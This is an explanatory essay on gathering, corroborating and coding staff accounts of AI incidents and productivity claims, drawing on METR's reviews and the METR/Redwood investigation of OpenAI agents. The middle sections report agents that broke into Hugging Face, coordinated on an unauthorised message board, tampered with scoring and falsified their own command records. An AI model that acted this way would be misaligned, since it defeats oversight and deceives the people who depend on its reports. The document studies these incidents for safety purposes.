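The academic can honestly claim to be almost four times as fast and yet have produced little of value beyond a website.

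About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR suspects that those who did had thought a lot about the subject or held unusual views. It looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the measures of value. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both were overstating their gains. Two more made claims that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though the quantity was probably more impressive than the value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

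METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value from AI of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates closer to the truth. But it also suggests that they may have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps with less. The result shows only that people who know about this bias give lower estimates, not that telling people about a bias makes them more accurate.

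Anthropic studied its own staff in a similar way for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, published in December 2025. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude for about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. Anthropic acknowledged the study's weaknesses. People with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond, and they had to remember how they had worked a year earlier. Their answers weren't anonymous, and they all worked for the company that sells Claude. METR guesses that they may also have counted time saved on tasks they would never have done without AI.

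### The staff survey behind a safety claim

Anthropic has also used its employees' estimates to support a claim about catastrophic risk, where a flattering estimate could do more harm than in a productivity figure. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its tests of what the model could do on its own were no longer informative because the model did too well on them, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

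METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found several faults with the survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as people who thought it was 45%, which METR considered a significant problem. METR also doubted that people can estimate such things accurately, particularly how much better a model they have barely used might perform with improved tools.

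METR treated the small sample as a minor issue, but a sample of 16 people can't rule out much. By the formula for missed failures, if 18% of all staff would have said yes, there would still be about a 5% chance that 15 people chosen at random would all say no. Anthropic also didn't claim to have chosen the respondents at random.

The survey's wording may have nudged staff towards reassuring answers. Staff read in the title and opening sentence that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling people a survey's purpose, but it recommended more neutral wording.

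At first, five of the 16 gave an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they had meant, and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation than in a survey, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. Even without that pressure, following up with only those five would be a problem, because some of the other 11 might have misread the question in the opposite direction and nobody asked them. It would have been fairer to follow up with all 16.

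One of the five never gave a direct answer, but Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR wrote in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been accurate to say that 15 people thought the chance was below 50%, some of them after follow-up, and one didn't say. METR also published an updated review without this objection because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

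METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because it had tested the model itself and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. With only the evidence in the risk report, METR would probably have disagreed. The conclusion was probably right, but the survey provided little of the evidence for it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it redacted nothing.

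By November 2026 staff were estimating much larger gains, but METR trusted their estimates no more than before. It reviewed the same part of Anthropic's next risk report, from August, and according to KSL it found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In informal polls for METR's separate assessment, published the same day, staff estimated that they were 12 times as productive, which The Indian Express describes as double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain in productivity is not the same as the company's.

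Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had been rising at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as finding the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling of the pace but "challenging to interpret". The figures of 12 and 1.9 could both be right. Suppose, as an illustration, that half the time needed for a research result goes on waiting for training runs that AI doesn't shorten, and AI makes people 12 times as fast at the other half. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of:

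1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

It's also possible that people overestimated. The February survey may have made the model look weaker than it was, and the October polls may have made it look stronger, so a reader can't correct staff estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction.

### Why an event may be safer evidence than an estimate

An engineer who estimates how much faster AI makes her has to imagine how months of work would have gone without it, a comparison that developers in METR's trial got wrong. She doesn't need that comparison to describe the last time she stopped an agent, because she only has to remember one evening. The incident has a date, it probably left a log entry, and someone else may have been there.

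This argument is reasonable but mostly untested. METR's trial showed that estimates can be badly wrong, but its participants weren't asked to describe events, so it can't show that descriptions are better. People remembered events fairly accurately in the experiments on the cognitive interview, but most were onlookers with no job to protect. Nobody seems to have systematically checked incident accounts from an AI developer's staff against the logs.

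A collector could easily run the test by drawing 50 logged incidents at random and asking the people involved to describe them from memory. They could also estimate how many agents they had stopped in the past three months, and the collector would compare both sets of answers with the logs. The results would cover only what logs record, which excludes what Ruth expected to see on her screen.

Accounts of events are easier to withhold than estimates. Someone asked for a number will usually give one, but someone asked to describe an incident can say that nothing comes to mind. Accounts also contain many small estimates, such as "I had seconds to stop it" or "this happens all the time", which are no more reliable in a story than in a survey. A collector should mark these as estimates and look for logs that could confirm or correct them.

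METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers to estimate AI's value, since they may take a more detached view than the people doing the work. Managers are less suited to giving accounts of incidents, because they are usually further from what happened. In its survey of technical workers, METR asked about occasions when an AI had taken a harmful action and tried to hide the evidence, but it had not analysed those answers when it published the results.

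### Counting what people won't admit

Multiple-choice questions can leave some staff without a truthful answer. Verì's study of AI use at a software company, which relied on unrecorded calls by a colleague, reports a question about the company's AI policy. Employees could choose from three answers: they knew the policy and followed it, they were aware of it but unclear on the details, or they knew of no policy. None of these was true for an employee who knew the policy and broke it. Of 65 people, 59 chose one of the last two answers. Most of them may really have been unsure, but those were also the safest answers for anyone with something to hide.

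A list experiment lets people admit something without revealing it to anyone. The collector divides staff at random into two groups. One group gets a list of four harmless statements, such as these invented ones:

- I restarted a failed run.
- I worked after midnight.
- I reviewed code that an agent wrote.
- I gave a talk outside the company.

The other group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I approved an agent's action without reading it." Everyone reports only how many of the statements were true of them in the past month, so a reply of "two" doesn't show which two.

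Suppose the average is 1.6 in the group with four statements and 1.9 in the group with five. Random assignment should make the groups alike in every other way, so the extra 0.3 must come from the sensitive statement. About 30% of staff have therefore approved an action without reading it.

This estimate is very imprecise, because people's answers to the harmless statements vary and that variation has nothing to do with the question. If both groups have n people and their answers have a standard deviation of s, the 95% margin of error is:

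1.96 × s × √(2/n)

| People in each group | Margin of error when s = 1 | Range around an estimate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55 points | 0% to 85% |
| 100 | 28 points | 2% to 58% |
| 500 | 12 points | 18% to 42% |
| 3,000 | 5 points | 25% to 35% |

The method is therefore useless for a single team. With 50 people split into two groups, the result would be compatible with either nobody or most of the team having done it. Asking the same 50 people directly would give a margin of error of about 13 points, roughly the same as the list method gives with 1,000 people, but the estimate may still be wrong if people lie.

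Before running a list experiment, it helps to know how much staff lie when asked directly. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor (2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that direct questions were typically off by less than 10 percentage points. A list experiment could easily miss an error of that size, even with 500 people in each group. Staff who might lose their jobs may hide more than the people in those studies, but nobody knows how much more.

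List experiments also depend on people counting honestly and on the sensitive statement not changing how they count the others. Anyone who answers "five" when there are five statements reveals that the sensitive one is true of them, so at least one of the harmless statements should describe something few people do.

A large developer could reasonably use the method once across the whole company, while asking a separate group the question directly. If the list gives 30% and the direct question gives 10%, about two thirds of the people with the experience are not reporting it when asked, and a collector knows roughly how much the interviews are missing. The list produces no accounts, so somebody still has to talk to people in private to find out why, for example, one team approves actions without reading them.

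### Incident reports that companies write about themselves

Companies also present themselves, and in 2026 several published accounts of their own incidents. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research cite 11 sources for their claim that AI agents had escaped their developers' control that year. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote four of them, news organisations wrote five, and outside researchers wrote two. The two sources on incidents at Google and Meta are news stories.

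A company that writes its own report decides what to include. Anthropic's report of July 2026 covered three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. A second report, in October, described unintended actions by its models in evaluations and internal use, which the first report's title didn't mention. OpenAI publishes individual reports on misbehaving agents, including one that used the internet's address system to reach an outside chatbot. But Fortune reported in September that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents that used a German wiki as a message board.

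Companies also choose what to measure. Anthropic publishes the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", while OpenAI publishes how many days of agent work it uses for each day of human work. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies release such information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics. A reader can't compare the two companies, or tell whether a different measure would have made either look worse.

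Even a company that wanted to report everything would miss a lot. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that its monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. An incident in an unread transcript could go unreported without anyone deciding to hide it.

Outsiders can check some incidents much better than others. After the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could examine its own systems, and METR and Redwood Research later reviewed OpenAI's material. The research organisation Transluce found traces of rogue agents on urlquery.net, a public website for scanning suspicious links. When an agent misbehaves entirely within a developer's systems, as Ruth's did, it leaves no traces outside them, and the developer's description may be the only one.

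The best argument for believing these reports is that they contain things a company would rather not publish. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous material), and revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological risk because of it. Anthropic had little reason to invent such a fault. It also raised its rating for two of its four categories of risk, though neither went above "low". Embarrassing admissions like these are good evidence of the problems they describe, but they can't show that the company has disclosed every problem.

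Anthropic left cyber risks out of the main categories in the same risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz finds this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and his objection is fair because AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations that year. He also points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but had not done so. METR reviewed two sections in the autumn, after Anthropic had published the report.

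Anthropic's dealings with METR are the strongest evidence of candour, but they also show its limits. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the company said in August that its models had not yet sped up its research enough to make two years' progress in one, a threshold at which it had promised stricter precautions. METR was already working inside the company by then, at Anthropic's invitation, and found that the pace had roughly doubled by October. Anthropic gave METR this access in the months before it sold shares to the public, which a company concerned only with its image would probably not have done.

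However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to speed up, which would increase the danger. Both reasons are plausible, but readers can't tell from the gaps whether a particular deletion protects the public or the company.

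Readers should therefore treat a published incident report, like Ruth's account, as a description by someone who was there and has an interest in how it sounds. If a collector can interview staff, it helps to show the report to those involved in the incident and ask what they would add.

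## Checking accounts and drawing conclusions from them

Corroboration means checking an account against evidence that doesn't depend on the person who gave it. It can catch omissions, faulty memories and flattering versions, so the collector doesn't have to guess at the speaker's motives. It works best on one claim at a time, because a person can correctly remember when an incident happened and still be wrong about its cause.

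### Breaking one account into claims

Ruth, the invented engineer who stopped an agent from overwriting the only copy of some evaluation results, made claims about events (what happened), perceptions (what she saw, expected or believed) and causes (why it happened). For each claim, the collector asks what evidence would exist if it were false, then looks for it. The findings in the table are also invented.

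| Ruth's claim | Kind | Evidence that could contradict it | What the collector finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent locked the folder six minutes after starting | Event | The run log | Start at 11:04, lock at 11:10 |
| She had switched off the nightly copying two weeks before | Event | The commits (saved changes) to the copying program | Her login made the change 15 days before |
| The colleague who started the agent was asleep | Event | His chat messages, and his own account | He posted a message at 11:08 |
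| She saw the lock before she read the transcript | Perception | Access logs for the dashboard and the transcript | Dashboard at 11:12, transcript at 11:30 |
| She took the lock for a misdirected test | Perception | Anything she wrote before 11:30 | Nothing |
| The test run pointed at the real folder | Cause | The agent's transcript and settings, and a repeat run on dummy files | The settings name the real folder, and the repeat overwrites the dummy files |
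| An early lock means a misdirected test | Cause | Other jobs that took early locks | Only 4 of 200 threatened real data |

The chat message contradicts Ruth's claim that her colleague was asleep, but she may well have believed it. If so, her decision not to message him made sense, and the developer has learned that on-call staff assume nobody will answer at night. A collector who judged the account only as a whole might have rejected it over this one mistake.

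The access logs can't confirm what Ruth saw, because a person can open a dashboard without noticing a lock. They could only have contradicted her, for instance if they had shown her opening the transcript at 11:09. Her accuracy about times is also a poor reason to trust her memory of what she expected, which is more open to hindsight bias.

Ruth was right about the cause of this incident, but the other jobs show that early locks are usually harmless.

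Evidence that looks independent may come from the speaker. If Ruth wrote the ticket, it will agree with her account even if both are wrong. The commit that switched off the copying is independent evidence of what changed and when, but Ruth wrote the message explaining it. The same problem arises with a colleague who heard the story at a review meeting, and with any detail Ruth learned from the log during her interview.

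Checking an account can also expose the person who gave it. A collector who asks the infrastructure team for the log of one Tuesday night comes close to revealing who talked. It's safer to request a month of logs from several teams and look up that night privately.

### When witnesses disagree or no record exists

Suppose Ruth says the dashboard row was green, while the colleague who started the agent insists that the dashboard turns a row red whenever a job writes to the real folder. The collector could look at the dashboard's code and find that someone removed the red warning in June because it went off too often. Ruth's account is then correct, and the colleague's was correct until June. By following up the disagreement, the collector has also learned that the colleague was relying on a warning that no longer existed, which neither witness knew.

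Many disagreements arise because witnesses were looking at different screens, using different time zones or giving different meanings to a word like "stopped". The collector should therefore ask each witness separately what they could see and when, without passing on what the other said. If the disagreement remains, the collector should keep both versions and work out which conclusions depend on it. Siding with the majority is a bad way to settle it, because several people may share a mistaken assumption that only one witness checked. Siding with the most senior witness is no better, because a manager probably saw less of the incident directly.

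A missing record is evidence against a claim only if the event would normally have left one. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the search, and c the chance that a true event would have left a record. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to:

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

Suppose the collector initially thinks an account is 50% likely to be true. If the system records such events 90% of the time, finding no record reduces the probability to 9%. If it records them 10% of the time, finding no record reduces it only to 47%. When an engineer says she cut off an agent's access, the access log should show it, so a missing entry counts heavily against her account. If an engineer says he nearly gave an agent wider permissions, there would be no trace even if he is telling the truth.

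When no record of an event could exist, the collector can look for side effects (perhaps the person involved opened the permissions page), ask others on the same team about similar moments, or have the developer start recording that kind of event. Until there is corroborating evidence, the claim should stay in the collection, labeled as uncorroborated. An unconfirmed claim can justify a test that takes little effort, but not a finding against a named person.

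### The review of the Hugging Face incident

The most thorough outside check of an AI incident so far relied mainly on records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes this check, which METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The three investigators spent six days on site over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, and from 1.2 million entries on an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up. The entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

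At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the sender of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

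OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, though for six of those they could not find the exact action. If agents outside the set had sent 5% of the messages, the chance of finding at most one such message in the sample would have been about 4%. The check is worth copying because it uses a random sample from one source to measure how complete another is. Without it, readers might have assumed that an account based on less than a third of the activity was complete.

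The records contained facts that no employee could have reported, because nobody was watching the agents as they worked. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their task and joined anyway, mostly hoping to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, the alert that led the company to connect its agents with the attack came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

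But in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified the record of its own commands. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. A transcript is therefore partly the agent's own version of events, and a collector who uses one to check an engineer's account should compare it with a log that the agent could not alter.

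OpenAI also limited what the investigators could learn and publish. It restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could request data but not query OpenAI's infrastructure directly. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had made unavailable to its own researchers too. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 word-for-word extracts of the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than 100 in the private one.

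According to The Decoder, METR has said that fully investigating such an incident, including its origins in training, could take weeks or months. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators any further information they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that developers tell evaluators that reason.

### What staff could have added

Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine researchers who were investigating the incident, mainly about how the agents behaved and how OpenAI had assembled the data. Even these conversations produced leads that were not in the records. Several researchers said that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, which might explain why they were so willing to help each other. The investigators could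 not pursue that idea because it was out of scope.

They also found that a large group of agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They write "We don't know why," but suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs. Somebody at OpenAI may have ended them, or may know what did.

Staff accounts could have added most about the weeks before the attack, when people saw warning signs and had to decide what they meant. According to OpenAI, around 26 May a team noticed an agent using a message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. At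 that point, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff gave that advice, or why the leaders didn't learn what the staff knew. An interviewer using the critical decision method would ask the staff what they saw on 27 June, what they expected the agents to do next, what would have been lost by stopping the run, and whom they told. Perhaps they had seen agents leave notes before without consequence, or lacked the authority to stop someone else's evaluation. These explanations require different remedies, and system logs are unlikely to show which is right.

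The interviewer would have to guard against hindsight, since nobody on 27 June knew what would happen in July. OpenAI says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and that it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents.

### Sorting many accounts into categories

After checking each account, the collector sorts the accounts into categories to find patterns. Researchers call this coding. A workable procedure is to read about 20 accounts, draft categories that bear on the safety question, and write a rule for each category with an example that belongs and one that narrowly doesn't. Two people then try the rules on the same accounts, rewrite the rules that caused disagreement, and start again from the first account with the final rules.

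The wording of a rule can greatly change the result. Wijk and colleagues had a model search the transcripts for agents that showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and it found them in at least 20% of cases. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other forms of tampering with the scoring, gave about 50%. Readers need to see the rule to interpret either figure.

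In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers into four types of root cause: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Engineers cross-checked the data. Two people first tested draft classification rules on about a fifth of the incidents and revised the rules. Five engineers then classified about 31 incidents each.

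Many incidents have more than one cause, so the rules required engineers to choose whichever cause came first in the written summary. This makes it easy for two engineers to agree, but the category then depends on the order in which someone wrote the summary. Ruth's incident would be an operational failure if her summary began with the copying, but a configuration failure if it began with the folder. For near misses, it's usually better to let one account belong to several categories, because fixing any one of the causes might have prevented the incident.

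### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially when most accounts belong in one category. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how much better they do than luck alone:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read 50 invented accounts and decide whether each one involves a safeguard that someone had switched off.

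| | Coder B says yes | Coder B says no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A says yes | 25 | 5 |
| Coder A says no | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 accounts, or 80%. Each coder says yes to 30 accounts, or 60%. If they had handed out their answers at random in those proportions, both would say yes 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both would say no 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so they would agree on 52%. Kappa is therefore:

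(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

The coders achieved 58% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. This counts as "moderate" on a widely used scale, though the scale's cut-offs are a convention. With only 50 accounts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 81%, a range from fair to excellent. The ten disagreements are more useful than the overall figure because they show which rule needs rewriting.

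Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, if the category is rare. Suppose the coders are looking for deliberate sabotage. Both say no to 44 accounts, both say yes to 2, and they disagree on 4, with each coder alone saying yes to two of them. They agree on 92% of accounts, but kappa is only 0.46. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because the coders agreed on only two of the six accounts that either of them called sabotage.

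Ranganathan and colleagues had 31 randomly chosen incidents coded a second time and report agreement of about 90% and a kappa of 0.89, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.00. These two figures are slightly inconsistent. About 60% of all their incidents fell into one category, and if the sample had a similar mix, 90% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.83. Agreement on 29 of the 31, or 94%, would give 0.89. Either result is good, but it shows only that engineers applied the rules consistently, including the rule about whichever cause came first.

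The level of agreement also depends on when researchers measure it. Paul and Nandy, who studied failures in systems built from several AI components, report a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds in which their coders reconciled differences. People who have talked through their disagreements will agree more, so the figure is a poor guide to how well two newcomers would agree using the same rules. A collector should also report the agreement measured before any discussion.

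In the diary study by Davis and colleagues, the categories for the engineer's 88 field notes went through 11 versions before they settled. A co-author then coded ten of the notes without seeing the engineer's labels. The two coders agreed on the broad class of all ten, on 6 of 7 at a more detailed level and on 5 of 7 at the most detailed. Perfect agreement on ten notes is encouraging but weak evidence, since two coders who disagree on a quarter of all notes would still have about a 6% chance of agreeing on all ten. Readers can put more trust in the broad classes than in the detailed ones.

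### When a language model does the coding

Davis and colleagues used language models to tidy the notes, suggest themes and find related changes in the code, but made the final decisions themselves. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to work this way, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and produced more than a thousand pages.

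The agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified records missed several cases. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the board's messages by project. It could not reliably distinguish messages about tampering with transcripts from those about tampering with the scoring, so the investigators merged the two categories.

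A subtler fault was that the summaries tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A model summarising staff accounts could likewise repeat an engineer's excuses uncritically. It might also turn a hesitant remark into a confident finding.

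GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident they would have noticed. They think a person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, though nobody could have read that much material in six days.

Most collections of staff accounts are small enough that people should read every account. Two people can read 200 in a couple of weeks. If there are thousands, a model can do a first sort, provided people also read a random sample of the accounts it rejected. In an invented example, a model assigns 40 of 400 accounts to a category. The collector reads 50 of the other 360 and finds three that belong there, which suggests that the model missed about 22 in all. Measuring agreement (kappa) between two runs of the model can't replace this check, because the model can make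 the same mistake both times.

### Which conclusions the accounts support

An account shows that something can happen and can suggest how. But even a hundred accounts don't show how often it happens, unless the collector knows how they relate to everything that happened.

| Conclusion | What it takes |
|---|---|
| This failure can happen here | One corroborated account |
| It happens in this way | An account to suggest the mechanism, and a test or other cases to rule out alternatives |
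| It happens in at least five ways | A set of corroborated accounts that differ in the relevant respect |
| Most incidents are of this type | A complete set of incidents, or a random sample of them |
| It happens in one run in a thousand | A count of the incidents and a count of the runs |
| It has become rarer | The same counts for both periods, with staff equally willing to report |
| It never happens here | A search that would very probably have found it |

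The two studies of production incidents show the difference. Ranganathan and colleagues included every incident above a set severity in their service over three months, so they can say that about 60% of those incidents began in the software that runs the models. Paul and Nandy's 150 incidents are only the ones they collected. About 25% of them began in the component that retrieves documents, but that share could reflect unreliable retrieval, projects that use a lot of retrieval, or developers who write up retrieval failures more carefully.

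To calculate a failure rate, a collector needs to know how many times the failure could have happened. Twelve accounts of agents writing to the wrong folder would be alarming if there were 1,000 runs, but might not be if there were 10 million. Dividing the 12 by the number of runs would still give too low a rate, because some incidents never reached the collector. It's better to draw 2,000 runs at random from the logs and count how many include a write to the wrong folder. If three do, the estimated rate is 0.15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03% to 0.44%.

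Comparing incidents only with each other leads to false conclusions about their causes. If eight out of ten near misses happened at night, and 80% of all agent runs did too, then night runs are no more dangerous than day runs, and the pattern is no reason to blame tiredness. The collector needs a sample of uneventful runs from the same period, and should ask the same questions about them.

### Do near misses predict accidents?

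Managers often want to use near misses as an early measure of danger, on the theory that fewer near misses mean fewer accidents. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he claimed that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety posters still show this ratio as a triangle or pyramid, and many people take it to mean that reducing accidents without injury will also reduce those with major injuries.

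The evidence for Heinrich's ratio is poor. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check it because Heinrich's records aren't available, and that Heinrich changed his description of the data between editions. Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million reported accidents in 1969 and found a quite different ratio, with 600 harmless incidents for every serious injury. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) found that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of killing passengers, although fatal crashes are so rare that this evidence is weak too.

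The biggest problem is that minor and major accidents often involve different hazards. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel chaired by the former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had wrongly treated improving injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Preventing falls and cut hands does little to prevent an explosion. Similarly, a developer could halve the number of test files that agents overwrite without making it any harder for an agent to break out of its sandbox.

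Even for a single hazard, near misses can rise or fall as accidents become less frequent. Suppose 100 runs a year point at the wrong folder, and staff catch 80 of them, so the developer has 80 near misses and loses data 20 times. If a better dashboard lets staff catch 95, near misses rise to 95 and losses fall to 5. If the developer instead halves the number of misdirected runs and staff still catch 80%, near misses fall to 40 and losses to 10.

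There is better support for a more modest version of Heinrich's idea, that near misses and accidents of the same type share causes, whatever the ratio between them. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) tested this on British railways and found significant differences in only 3 of 21 types of cause. If the same is true of AI agents, a developer can learn from near misses what to fix before an accident happens. It should record the number of misdirected runs separately from the share that staff catch.

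### Using accounts in hazard analyses and safety cases

A hazard analysis is a systematic list of the ways a system could cause harm and the safeguards against each. Accounts can add a hazard that nobody had listed, or show that a listed safeguard isn't working. In an invented analysis, a developer assumes that 1 run in 100 points at the wrong folder, that staff miss 30% of those, and that the second copy is unavailable 1% of the time. The chance of losing data in any one run is then:

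0.01 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00003

That gives a risk of 3 in 100,000. But we know from Ruth's account that there was no second copy for two weeks. During that time the last factor was 1, so the risk was 3 in 1,000, a hundred times higher. The figure for staff is also in doubt, because she looked at the dashboard only out of boredom. Her account gives the developer a reason to find out how often other engineers switch off the copying, though it would need logs to do so.

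A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Incident accounts weaken a safety case most when it makes absolute claims, using words like "always" and "cannot". One corroborated account of a missing second copy refutes "A second copy always exists", but it barely affects "A second copy exists 99% of the time". A lack of accounts is much weaker evidence in favor of a safety case, because the developer may have asked the wrong people.

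Accounts could test OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if the claim is right, the alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the agents. On 27 June an alert did reach responders, who identified the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Whether this rule would have stopped the run depends on what the responders were thinking that day. If they understood that the activity was real but doubted they had the authority to interrupt an evaluation, the rule would have given them that authority. If they thought the activity was harmless, they might have dismissed the alert as a false positive even under the new rule.

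## Using accounts to change practice, and whether it works

A corroborated account improves safety only if someone changes something because of it, and often nobody does. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3% of hospital incident reports included written recommendations for preventing a repeat, even after staff had processed the reports.

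### From a finding to a lasting change

Concentrating on the person in an account can easily lead an organisation to fix the wrong thing. In July 2026 the High Court in England recorded that submissions for the Crown Prosecution Service had cited two legal authorities that don't exist. Generative AI may have invented them. Someone spotted them before the main hearing, and the service checked 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer. An opinion piece on Apolitical, a website for public servants, calls this proportionate but points out that it only shows whether that lawyer had repeated the error, when other lawyers may still be working in the same way.

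Ruth, the invented engineer who saved the only copy of some evaluation results, had herself switched off the nightly copying when space ran out. Her employer could check whether she had switched it off anywhere else, but any other engineer could still do the same. A better record of what to do might look like this:

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Finding | Any engineer can switch off copying without telling the teams that rely on it |
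| Owner | The head of storage |
| Change | Copying restarts after 24 hours unless the team that owns the data agrees to leave it off |
| Trial | Switch off copying for a dummy folder, let a test run overwrite it two days later, and try to restore it |
| Feedback | The collector tells Ruth what changed, by 1 May |
| Later check | In August, someone from another team repeats the trial |

The owner needs a budget and authority over the system, because restarting the copying will fail if the disk is full. The trial matters because a change that sounds sensible might not have prevented the original incident. A reminder to "take care with backups" would not have helped Ruth, who knew what she was switching off.

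Changes that don't depend on anyone's attention are usually safer. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) describes two attempts. A Canadian hospital tried to prevent transfusion errors with a new form that had a thick black box and the words "please read and sign". This didn't work well enough, and the hospital's researchers suggested an electronic signature that staff couldn't skip. In radiation oncology at Johns Hopkins, physicists hid the treatment fields that a patient didn't need that day, and afterwards nobody reported a treatment out of sequence.

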